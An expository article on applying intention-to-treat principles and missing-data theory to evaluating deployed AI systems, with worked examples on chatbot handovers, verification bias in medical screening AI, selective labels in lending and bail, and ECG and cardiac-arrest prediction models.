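# Intention-to-treat principles for evaluating deployed AI whose actions shape the data

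## The intention-to-treat principle and the problem it solves

Intention-to-treat (ITT) is the rule that analysts of a randomised experiment should count every case in the group it was randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. A patient assigned to surgery who refuses the operation still counts in the surgery group. Medical statisticians developed the rule in the 1950s and early 1960s because patients kept dropping out of trials or switching treatments, and those who did were rarely typical of the rest.

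When a deployed AI system's actions affect which cases end up in the data, a success rate computed from those cases can be badly wrong. For example, a support chatbot may pass difficult customers to a human, and a program that reads medical scans may mark some as normal, after which nobody looks at them again.

### Assignment, action, record, outcome

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system handles support requests better than its staff do. Comparing last month's AI cases with last month's staff cases could mislead, because the person or rule that routed the requests may have sent the easy ones to the AI. The company can instead toss a coin for each incoming request. This is random assignment, and the two groups of requests it produces are called arms. Because the toss doesn't depend on how complicated a request is or how angry the customer is, the arms will be similar in these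 respects, and in others nobody thought to measure, apart from differences due to luck. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current standard for reporting medical trials, says this protection against selection bias is usually the most important advantage of randomising. Another advantage is that the company can use probability theory to calculate how large a difference luck alone would produce.

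Four letters keep the bookkeeping straight:

- Z is the assignment: the arm that the coin toss put the request in (1 for the AI, 0 for staff).
- A is the system's action: what the AI did with the request, which here means finishing it or handing it to staff.
- R is 1 if anybody recorded how the request turned out, and 0 if nobody did.
- Y is the outcome itself: 1 if the customer's problem got solved, 0 if it didn't.

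Z is assigned at random before anything else happens. A, R and Y come later, and the difficulty of the request can affect all three. Y exists even when R = 0, since a customer's bill can still be wrong when no log shows it. Trial statisticians call it dropout, or attrition, when a case enters the experiment but its outcome never reaches the data.

### The support desk

In an invented example, half of 2,000 requests go to the AI and half go to staff. The AI finishes 700 of its 1,000 and solves 630 of those, which is 90%. The other 300 are hard, and it hands them to staff, who solve 150. Staff also solve 800 of their own 1,000. For now, we assume that somebody checks all 2,000 outcomes, so R = 1 throughout.

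Whether the AI did better than staff depends on which piles one compares:

| Comparison | AI | Staff | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| By assigned arm (intention-to-treat) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | −2 points |
| By who finished the request (as-treated) | 630 of 700 (90%) | 950 of 1,300 (73%) | +17 points |
| Leaving out the handovers (per-protocol) | 630 of 700 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | +10 points |

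In symbols, the intention-to-treat comparison is

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02,

where E[Y | Z = 1] means the average outcome among all the requests assigned to the AI, handovers included.

This comparison is fair because requests were assigned to the two arms at random. If 300 of the AI arm's requests were hard, then roughly 300 of the staff arm's requests were too, and staff had to handle them. The 700 requests that the AI finished have no comparable group in the staff arm, because nobody removed the hard requests there. The as-treated analysis also counts the requests that the AI passed on as the staff's, which lowers the staff's rate from 80% to 73%.

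The arithmetic goes a step further. Suppose staff solve hard requests at the same rate, 50%, whether those come straight from the customer or by way of the AI. Then they solved about 150 of the 300 hard requests in their own arm, and therefore about 650 of the remaining 700, or 93%. The AI solved 90% of the same sort of request. So even on the cases behind its impressive 90%, the AI did slightly worse than the staff did! (The supposition could be false, for instance if customers arrive from the AI already annoyed. The comparison by assignment doesn't need it.)

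A two-point difference could easily be due to chance in arms of this size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.6 to +1.6 points. So the experiment doesn't show that the AI arm is worse, but it doesn't support a lead of 10 or 17 points either. More data wouldn't make those figures valid. With 200,000 requests, the as-treated analysis would produce the same 17 points with much narrower error bars. It would also overrate an AI that passed on nearly every request. If the AI kept only the 100 easiest requests and solved 99 of them, it would score 99%.

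### How trials arrived at the rule

Concealed random assignment became famous in medicine through the British Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. It addressed bias in how patients were assigned to groups, but not bias caused by patients dropping out. In 1959, Louis Lasagna and Paul Meier described a typical report in which seventeen patients fail to complete the course, fifteen on regimen A and two on regimen B, and the analysis covers only the 113 who finished. The results therefore leave out whatever made fifteen patients stop regimen A.

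That March the statistician Austin Bradford Hill chaired a conference on controlled trials in Vienna, where several speakers arrived at the same answer. Peter Armitage, a colleague of Hill's, gave the example of a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for cancer. When surgeons start to operate, they will find that some patients are inoperable. Radiotherapists have less chance to discover this. If the analyst drops the inoperable patients, the surgery group loses its sickest members while equally sick people stay in the radiotherapy group. Armitage concluded that the inoperable patients had to stay in the analysis. He added that this also answers the clinician's practical question of whether to adopt a policy of surgery where possible or one of radiotherapy. Hill put the idea into the 1961 edition of his textbook, where he wrote of measuring "the intention to treat in a given way rather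 than the actual treatment". (The practice is older than the name. In a whooping cough vaccine trial that began in Virginia in 1936, Joseph Bell compared the groups of children as he had originally drawn them, although some in the vaccine group never had the vaccine.) By the end of the 1980s, regulators in the United States and the Nordic countries had endorsed the approach in their guidelines, as Lewis and Machin recount in *Intention to treat* (1993).

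David Newell later used a trial of coronary bypass surgery to show how much a result can depend on the way patients are grouped. Two-year mortality was 7.8% among patients assigned to medical treatment and 5.3% among patients assigned to surgery, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.17). When he regrouped the patients by the treatment they had actually received, the P value fell to 0.003 and surgery looked far better than the trial justified. Hollis and Campbell (1999), in *What is meant by intention to treat analysis?*, explain this bias with a trial of surgery for angina. Some patients assigned to surgery died before their operation, and unless the analyst counts those deaths in the surgery group, surgery seems safer than it is.

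A recent Brazilian trial, described in *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026), is even closer to the support desk example. It compared two ways of helping patients with acute respiratory failure breathe without a tube: high-flow oxygen through the nose and noninvasive ventilation. Of the 1,766 patients, 117 switched from one to the other. Some got worse on oxygen, and their doctors tried ventilation to avoid intubating them; others couldn't tolerate ventilation or didn't improve on it. Excluding the patients who were deteriorating on oxygen would make the oxygen group look healthier than it was.

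Differences in how faithfully patients take their pills can distort a comparison. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large heart disease trial that Hollis and Campbell also discuss, patients who took the drug clofibrate faithfully had a substantially lower five-year death rate than patients who took it poorly. The investigators found the same pattern in the placebo group, so the lower death rate was not evidence that clofibrate worked. People who take their pills differ from people who don't in ways that matter for survival.

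### What the rule asks for

The full intention-to-treat principle requires experimenters to keep every case in its assigned group, try to follow every case to its outcome, and account for every case in the analysis. Much the same three requirements appear in the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American drug regulator's edition of an international guideline. People often remember only the grouping and forget the follow-up. *Strategy for intention to treat analysis in randomised trials* (White, Horton and colleagues, 2011) states that a trial that makes no attempt to follow patients after they quit treatment cannot claim to follow the principle. On the support desk, this means finding out what happened to the 300 handed-over requests, even though the AI was no longer working on them.

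Researchers use the term "intention to treat" in different ways. Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, a tutorial for people who review medical evidence, divide the approach into analysing people as assigned and measuring the outcome for everyone, and warn that some authors use the label after doing only one of these. Akl, Johnston and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis*, prefer to use the term only for analysing people as assigned and to handle missing data as a separate problem. Their convention is also cleaner for AI systems, because a handover and a gap in the log are different events with different remedies.

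Unlike an intention-to-treat analysis, an as-treated analysis compares cases by what they actually received. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the cases that stuck closely enough to their assigned treatment. A complete-case analysis keeps only the cases with R = 1. Even people explaining these labels sometimes misuse them (Ferreira and Tanni write "per-protocol" for analysing patients by the treatment they received), and "modified intention-to-treat" has no fixed meaning. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* advises avoiding "modified intention-to-treat" and "per protocol" as labels and stating exactly who is in each analysis, and in which group.

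Some methodologists think trials rely too heavily on intention-to-treat. Murray, Swanson and Hernán (2019), in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials*, object that it measures the effect of being assigned a treatment, whereas a patient usually wants to know the effect of taking it. In their example, the Women's Health Initiative trial, assignment to hormone therapy after menopause raised the rate of breast cancer by about a quarter (a hazard ratio of 1.25). But after six years, only 58% of women in the hormone arm and 62% in the placebo arm were still taking their assigned pills. The estimated hazard ratio for women who kept to the protocol was 1.68, which a woman who intends to take the pills as directed would surely want to know. Diluting an effect through nonadherence is most dangerous with harms, because it makes a harmful treatment look safer. Dodd,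 White and Williamson (2012), in *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials*, advise against relying on intention-to-treat when assessing harms.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't make the AI's 90% a reliable estimate. For a trustworthy per-protocol estimate, Murray and colleagues require a precise definition of following the protocol, data on the factors that predict both adherence and outcome, and an adjustment for those factors, rather than just excluding the people who strayed and comparing the rest. The support desk would have to measure how hard each request was by something other than whether the AI handed it over. A company deciding whether to switch the AI on will get the handovers too, so the comparison by assignment is already the right one for that decision. An engineer trying to improve the AI's answers may want a different quantity,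 and would have to say beforehand how it treats handovers, which trial regulators would class as intercurrent events.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

All of this assumed that somebody checked all 2,000 outcomes. Suppose instead that the company's log stops at handover, so that R = 0 for those 300 requests. Intention-to-treat still compares all 1,000 requests assigned to the AI with all 1,000 assigned to staff, but 300 values of Y are now missing, and no rule about grouping can fill them in. Based on the log, the AI arm could have solved anywhere from 630 to 930 requests. A complete-case analysis drops the 300 requests and gives 90% again, the same figure as the per-protocol analysis, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

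The FDA guideline distinguishes stopping a treatment from leaving the study. If a patient stops taking the drug but still turns up for appointments, the trial can use their outcome, whereas nobody sees the outcome of a patient who moves away and stops answering letters. An AI's handover resembles stopping the treatment, but the company's own engineers have made it resemble leaving the study too by closing the log at that point.

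Analysts can fill in missing data with estimates (imputation), which formally returns every case to the analysis, but how useful this is depends on the assumption behind the estimates. White and colleagues discuss an Alzheimer's trial whose investigators carried forward the last measured score of each patient who left. Critics replied that this in effect assumes the disease stops progressing when the patient leaves. Patients with no measurements after randomisation can contribute to a result only through assumptions that nobody can test, so White and colleagues think analysts should worry less about including everyone and more about which assumption is plausible. Three of them made this point in the title of a later paper, *Including all individuals is not enough* (2012). The danger is greatest when the reason a case was lost is related to the outcome it would have had (informative censoring).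 A textbook example is an AI that hands over hard cases and has a log that ends at the handover.

### How often trials follow their own rule

The record of medical trials, which have protocols, statisticians and journal referees, gives some idea of how hard the rule is to follow. Hollis and Campbell searched four leading journals, the *BMJ*, the *Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for all reports of randomised trials published in 1997. Of these reports, 119 (48%) mentioned an intention-to-treat analysis. Fifteen of the 119 had not analysed patients as assigned, twelve of them because they left out people who never started the treatment. Another 99 seemed to have analysed patients as assigned, though only 34 of those said so.

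One of the fifteen compared hysterectomy with a lesser operation, endometrial resection, for heavy menstrual bleeding. Its "intention to treat" analysis omitted 26 women, 13% of the total, who withdrew between assignment and surgery. The researchers contacted ten of them. Four of the six assigned to resection had gone on to have a hysterectomy, and three of the four assigned to hysterectomy had chosen resection. Most of the ten had switched operations, so their loss from the analysis was hardly random.

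Missing outcomes were the bigger failure. Of the 119 trials, 89 were missing the primary outcome for some patients, and 29 were missing it for more than 10% of patients. Of the 89, 44 ran a complete-case analysis and 15 filled in the missing values, most often by carrying the last observation forward. Only one tried a range of methods to check whether its conclusion held.

Use of the term has since grown faster than use of the method. Dodd and colleagues examined 100 trials from the same four journals in 2008 and found the phrase in 83% of them. Among the trials that used it, 22% excluded patients who hadn't received their assigned treatment, compared with 13% in the earlier survey, though a rise of that size could be chance (P = 0.086). Forty-two of the 100 reports omitted the number of patients who had started treatment. Specialist fields can look worse. *Reporting of flow diagrams in randomised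 controlled trials* (2023), a survey of 544 dental trial reports, found that 84.6% didn't indicate whether the analysis was intention-to-treat or per-protocol. *Antenatal Physical Activity Interventions and Pregnancy Outcomes* (2025), a review of exercise trials in pregnancy, found that five of 40 trials used intention-to-treat and fourteen excluded the women who hadn't complied.

There is some evidence that these departures change the results. *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials* (Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues, 2015) found larger treatment effects in trials that deviated from the standard approach than in trials that reported following it, though other differences between the two groups might partly explain the gap. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), a review of this literature, reports a ratio of odds ratios of 0.80 (95%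 confidence interval 0.69 to 0.94) for trials with a "modified" analysis. That is an exaggeration of about a fifth, but the figure rests on a single study. Dropout above 20% showed no such pattern (1.07, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.25), and across the studies in the review, attrition was associated with inflated effects in some and reduced effects in others. Readers therefore can't correct every result with missing outcomes by a fixed amount, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on which cases went missing and why.

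## How an AI system's outputs decide which cases are recorded

Patients in clinical trials usually go missing because they quit, move away or stop answering letters. When cases go missing from the records of a deployed AI system, the cause is often something the system did. There are five common routes:

- The outcome can happen only if the system approves the case. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.
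- Staff test only the cases that the system flags.
- A human takes over, so nobody sees how the system would have finished.
- The user leaves before anybody can tell whether the system helped.
- A filter deletes the record.

On each route, the system's action (A) affects whether anybody records the outcome (R). Random assignment (Z) doesn't prevent this. It makes the cases in the two arms similar at the start, but if the AI in one arm flags more cases or approves fewer than the AI in the other, the recorded cases will no longer be similar.

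### Outcomes that exist only after approval

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges can consult a risk assessment tool, a program that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Only defendants who go home have a chance to miss trial, so nobody finds out whether those in jail would have turned up.

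Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and data are selectively labelled when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The definition also fits when a program makes the decisions.

Lending works the same way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting, as a graduate student, for a microlender that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. Half of the comparison was easy. If an officer had approved a loan and the AI predicted a default, the repayment data showed which of them was right. But if the officer had refused and the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment data. (When both refuse, the outcome is also unknown, but it makes no difference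 to which of them did better.)

Once an AI makes the lending decisions itself, its refusals create the gap in the data. The lender can calculate how many approved borrowers defaulted, but not how many refused applicants would have repaid. An AI could therefore achieve a very low default rate by lending only to the safest tenth of applicants. D'Amour points out that bad loans cost the lender money, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicants. Only the bad loans show up in the lender's records, so a lender that tunes its system on those records will correct that kind of mistake and may never notice the wrongful refusals. Liu and colleagues cite research in which testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

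How a database stores an outcome that never happened affects what analysts conclude from it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as the true outcome multiplied by an indicator of selection, or R × Y in the notation used here. If Y = 1 means missing court, the recorded label is 0 for both a jailed defendant and a released defendant who turned up on time. An analyst who uses that column without looking at R will wrongly conclude that the defendants judges thought too risky to release never missed court.

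### Sampling bias and changed outcomes

Ordinary sampling bias is often easier to repair. If a telephone poll reaches too few young people, the pollsters can give each young respondent more weight, because they know everybody's age and did reach some young people.

Selective labels often break both conditions. A judge may have reacted to something in the courtroom that no data set contains. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers a range of possible results, and gives a single estimate only if it assumes that the recorded information accounts for the selection. The other condition, positivity, requires that every kind of case has some chance of a recorded outcome. It can fail even when the data contain everything the judge knew, because if judges jail every defendant of a certain kind, there are no released defendants of that kind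 to give extra weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels even with no hidden information. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing labels. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but any prejudice they share would carry over into the new labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, instead relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

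Selective labels also differ from recorded outcomes that the decision changed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithm-assisted human decisions, treats these "intervention effects" as a separate problem. Suppose a hospital's AI warns that a patient is about to have a heart attack, the doctors treat her, and she doesn't have one. Her outcome is in the database (R = 1), and the AI looks wrong although it may have been right. Finding missing outcomes wouldn't help with this problem, known as performativity. The two problems can occur together. In child welfare, as *Ground(less) Truth* notes, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observable only for reports that the agency chose to investigate, and an investigation may itself change what happens to the family.

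### Testing only the flagged cases

Medical statisticians call the second route verification bias. It occurs when whether a patient gets the definitive test depends on the result of the test under study. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, so they have little information about how many men below it have cancer.

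An AI that reads scans can produce the same gap. In an invented example, an AI reads scans from 10,000 people, 500 of whom are ill. It flags 1,000 people, 400 of them ill, and the hospital tests everyone it flags. The other 9,000 go home untested. Later, 30% of the 100 ill people among them and 5% of the 8,900 healthy ones come back, and the hospital tests them too.

| | Ill, everyone | Healthy, everyone | Ill, recorded | Healthy, recorded |
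|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 30 | 445 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 430 | 1,045 |
| Share the AI got right | 80% | 94% | 93% | 43% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people that the AI flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it doesn't flag. Sensitivity calculated from the records is too high because they include all 400 ill people the AI flagged but only 30 of the 100 it missed. Specificity is too low because the records include all 600 false alarms but only 445 of the 8,900 healthy people the AI didn't flag. A hospital that relied on these records would think its AI was very sensitive but raised far too many false alarms. It might then raise the threshold for a flag, which would make the AI miss more ill people.

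For sensitivity, the error follows a simple formula. If s is the true sensitivity and r is the share of missed patients who get tested anyway, then

recorded sensitivity = s / (s + (1 − s) × r) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.93.

If no missed patient ever comes back, r is 0 and the recorded sensitivity is 100% for any AI that catches at least one patient. The recorded share of flagged people who are ill, 40%, is still correct because the hospital tests everyone the AI flags.

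An obvious correction is to use the unflagged people who were tested to represent the unflagged people who weren't. Cronin and Vickers apply a standard method of this kind to an invented cancer screening programme with 500 patients. It changes the estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57% and the specificity from 58% to 91%.

The same correction would give a badly wrong estimate for the 10,000 scans. Of the 475 unflagged people who came back, 30 (6.3%) were ill. Applying that rate to all 9,000 unflagged people implies 568 missed patients rather than 100, and a sensitivity of 400/968, or 41%. This corrected figure understates the AI's sensitivity by 39 points, whereas the raw records overstate it by 13. The correction assumes that ill and healthy people with the same scan result are equally likely to get tested, but here the ill people were six times as likely to get tested, presumably because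 they felt ill.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity can depend on a few people. In Cronin and Vickers's example, 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy anyway and five of them had cancer. If only one had, the corrected sensitivity would be 87% instead of 57%. They found a real example in a study of a self-collected swab test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study gave 122 of its 435 participants the definitive examination and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

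### Verification bias in deployed medical AI

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis, using portable X-ray machines and an AI program, qXR, that scores each image from 0 to 1. For most of the study they asked for a sputum sample if the score reached 0.1, though the cut-off was 0.5 for the first month and 0.2 for the next four. About 83% of people scored below 0.1 and had no sputum test. Of the 7,219 people with valid test results, 382 were positive.

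Only people who scored 0.1 or higher were tested, so a cut-off of 0.1 would have a sensitivity of 100% among them, and the researchers had to assume what share of the others would have tested positive. If that share was 0.1%, the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 0.5 has a sensitivity of 79.1%. If it was 0.3%, the sensitivity is 65.6%. The lower assumption has some support from another Ugandan study that tested everyone, and the higher one is the estimated national prevalence. A difference of two cases per thousand untested people therefore changes the sensitivity by more than 13 points. Specificity is 94.8% either way, because a few dozen extra cases hardly change the number of healthy people.

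Sung and colleagues allowed for cases that the AI missed, but *Artificial intelligence: a useful tool in active tuberculosis screening among vulnerable groups in Romania* did not. It defined a case as a person with an AI score above 0.40 and a positive laboratory test, and drew its controls from people with a lower score and a negative test. A person with tuberculosis and a low score fits neither group, although the study set out to assess the risk of missing such people.

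In breast screening, some programmes have considered letting an AI dismiss the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies with about a million screening examinations and found that readings with AI detected about as many cancers as conventional readings (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). They named verification bias as the main limitation. Only seven of the studies checked a cancer registry to see whether women with a negative result later had cancer, though elsewhere they count eleven that included cancers found between screenings. Most of the 13 ran an AI over old mammograms, so if the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had sent home, there was no biopsy from that visit to show whether it was right.

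A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem by comparing arms as assigned. One of the 13 studies, the Swedish trial MASAI, found 244 cancers among 39,996 women whose mammograms radiologists read with AI support, and 203 among 40,024 women who had the standard reading by two radiologists. Because assignment was random, the two arms should have contained about the same number of cancers, so the AI arm found roughly a fifth more, although chance could explain some of the gap. This comparison doesn't require testing the women with negative results, but it gives only the ratio between the two sensitivities, so both arms could have missed many cancers.

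The definitive test may be too invasive to give to everyone. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of AI for thyroid nodules, found that verification bias was the most frequent bias in the studies it covered, because generally only surgically removed nodules had a confirmed diagnosis. Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for the other patients, such as waiting to see whether they develop symptoms. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, calls the resulting error differential verification bias and warns that it can go in either direction. Leaving out the untested patients usually makes estimated sensitivity too high and estimated specificity too low, as in the 10,000-case example.

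### Handovers, departures and deleted records

Companies testing automated cars on public roads have often put a safety driver behind the wheel. When the driver takes over, nobody learns whether the car would have braked in time. Drivers take over when something looks dangerous, so the kilometres the car drives by itself tend to be the easier ones.

After the support desk's AI hands over a case, the company can still look up whether the customer's problem was eventually solved, which is the only outcome an intention-to-treat comparison requires. No log can show whether the AI would have solved the problem on its own, so an engineer who wants to know when the AI should hand over has a selective labels problem.

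Users of a chat assistant can often rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. A user who leaves without rating may have got what they wanted or given up. If bad answers drive people away before they rate, the ratings will make the assistant look better than it is. The ratings will make it look worse than it is if satisfied users leave without rating while angry ones stay to complain. Evaluators can't tell which is happening from the number of ratings.

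Email spam filters are one example of deleted records. Spam that gets through lands in the inbox, where the user sees it and can report it. A genuine message that the filter catches goes to a folder few people read, and many email services empty that folder automatically after a few weeks. Unless the recipient looks in time, the evidence of the mistake is deleted with the message. Deletion can be less obvious in software logs. Suppose a coding tool sends its usage data when a session closes normally, and an analyst discards sessions with no closing entry as incomplete. The analysis then omits every session in which the tool crashed, so a version that crashes more often may seem no worse than one that doesn't.

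### Heart attack prediction from electrocardiograms

In the 10,000-case example, selective testing distorts the estimate of the AI's accuracy but doesn't change how well the AI reads scans. But if developers train an AI on selectively tested patients, it may learn something false. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) shows how this can happen with electrocardiograms (ECGs), the recordings of the heart's electrical activity that emergency departments use to look for heart attacks.

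Doctors can confirm a blocked artery only by catheterisation, which means threading a tube into the heart's arteries. The researchers used records from an American emergency department, covering 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation within ten days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They further trained three large pre-trained ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass operation. Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked the predictions for them against major cardiac events, including death, in the next 30 days.

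AUC measures a model's performance as the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. The three models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770 among the catheterised patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among the untested, which is worse than guessing. On average, the untested patients whom the models rated as safer had more cardiac events.

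Schubert and colleagues' explanation starts with heart disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Unstable angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood but doesn't yet die, can occur with a normal ECG. When a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors usually order catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have hidden disease, and a model trained on catheterised patients learns that a normal ECG is a bad sign.

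The simulation in the paper makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. In it, hidden disease has nothing to do with the ECG, but 90% of patients who have it also show some other warning sign, compared with 10% of patients who don't. Patients with the sign have a 90% chance of a test. For those without it, the chance rises from 5% with the most normal ECG to 90% with the most abnormal. So among patients with the most normal ECG, doctors test

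- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 81.5% of those with hidden disease, and
- 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of those without it.

By Bayes' rule, selection for testing multiplies the odds of hidden disease by 81.5/13.5, or about six. Among patients with the most abnormal ECGs, doctors test 90% of both groups, so the odds stay the same. When hidden disease made up 70% of all cases, even a model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients scored only 0.38 among the untested. Weighting the tested patients by their ECGs made no difference. Also weighting them by the warning sign raised the score to 0.638, but a real hospital may have no record of the sign that worried the doctor.

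The researchers also trained separate models for different kinds of heart attack on 14,367 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone catheterisation, and tried them on the untested American patients. The model for completely blocked arteries, which often leave clear traces on an ECG, scored 0.709. The model for unstable angina scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

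The headline comparison needs care because it uses different outcomes for the two groups, stents and bypasses for tested patients and cardiac events for untested patients. For the Chongqing models, the paper also gives results for cardiac events in both groups. The unstable angina model scored 0.486 for stents and bypasses among tested patients, 0.402 for cardiac events in the same patients, and 0.310 for cardiac events among untested patients. About half of the drop from 0.486 to 0.310 therefore came from the change of outcome. Untested patients can also have cardiac events for reasons that catheterisation would not have revealed, and some may have gone untested because they were too frail.

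Doctors chose whom to test in this study. If an AI chose patients from the ECG alone, people with the same ECG would have the same chance of a test, whether or not they had hidden disease, and this particular reversal wouldn't occur. It would return once some patients got tested because they felt ill, like the ones who came back in the 10,000-case example.

### Recovery after cardiac arrest

The hospital with the 10,000 scans could, at some expense, call everyone back and test them. In other settings, follow-up can't reveal the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) examined predictions of whether patients in a coma after cardiac arrest will recover. If doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out what would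 have happened with continued treatment.

The study used data from 2,497 patients at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. The researchers counted the outcome as known for 1,068 of them: 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 342 were still unresponsive at discharge or brain-dead. For the other 1,429, more than half, the researchers could not observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because the neurological outlook seemed poor, and 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

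The hospital has an outcome on file for every patient, so the gap here is easy to overlook. The traditional approach counts all 1,429 uncertain cases as failures to recover. Shen and colleagues object that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors stopped treatment. If doctors then rely on its predictions, they withdraw life support from patients with a bad prediction, those patients die, and the prediction seems correct. Dropping the 1,429 is no better, since 68% of the remaining patients recovered, compared with 29% of the whole group if all the uncertain cases count as failures.

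As a partial substitute for the missing outcomes, Shen and colleagues used judgments from an earlier study, *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 38 specialists spent a total of 1,032 hours reviewing the uncertain cases and estimating each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues then compared models by their accuracy for patients with known outcomes and by how far their predictions were from the experts' average estimate for the rest.

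| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately fitted to the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly fitted to the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A hospital comparing these networks by AUC would see no difference between them, although they give very different chances of recovery to more than half of its patients. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, does differ between them. It also shows how much agreement with the experts worsened the predictions. For patients with known outcomes, the third network scored worse than 0.25, the score for predicting a 50% chance for everybody.

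Agreement with the experts doesn't prove accuracy, either. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders did. The experts' typical estimate was below 1%, yet in 63.8% of cases at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, a threshold that clinicians in earlier research had considered important. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in 15.9% of cases, and they disagreed about whether it was that high in 47.9%.

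## When missing outcomes carry information

The damage a missing outcome does depends on why it is missing. At the hospital with 10,000 scans, the standard correction failed because feeling ill led people to come back for a test. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians still use the terms that grew out of his answer.

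### Three classes of missing data

The classes describe P(R = 1 | X, Y), the probability that somebody records the outcome of a case with measured characteristics X and outcome Y. X can include anything the data contain for every case, such as the length of a request or the score an AI gave a scan.

- Outcomes are missing completely at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same number for every case. A company that can't afford to check all its chatbot's conversations might check a random tenth of them.
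- Outcomes are missing at random, given X, if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Among cases with the same X, good and bad outcomes have the same chance of a record. A hospital could achieve this by drawing lots for follow-up tests, with better odds for patients whose scans the AI scored higher, as long as everyone who is drawn turns up.
- Outcomes are missing not at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) depends on Y even among cases with the same X. Users who got a wrong answer from a chatbot may be more likely to rate it than users who asked the same question and got a right one.

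"Missing at random" is an unfortunate name, since the hospital's lottery could heavily favour high scores and the missing outcomes would still count as missing at random. Usage also varies. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) allow missingness to depend on background characteristics even when data are missing "completely" at random.

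Suppose a coding tool solves 450 of 500 small tasks and 250 of 500 large ones, so its true success rate is 70%. The analyst knows the size of every task but sees only some outcomes.

| Which outcomes get recorded | Small tasks solved, recorded | Large tasks solved, recorded | Raw success rate | Rate with both sizes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all tasks (completely at random) | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% | 70% |
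| 40% of small, 10% of large (at random, given size) | 180 of 200 | 25 of 50 | 82% | 70% |
| 40% of solved, 10% of failed (not at random) | 180 of 185 | 100 of 125 | 90% | 89% |

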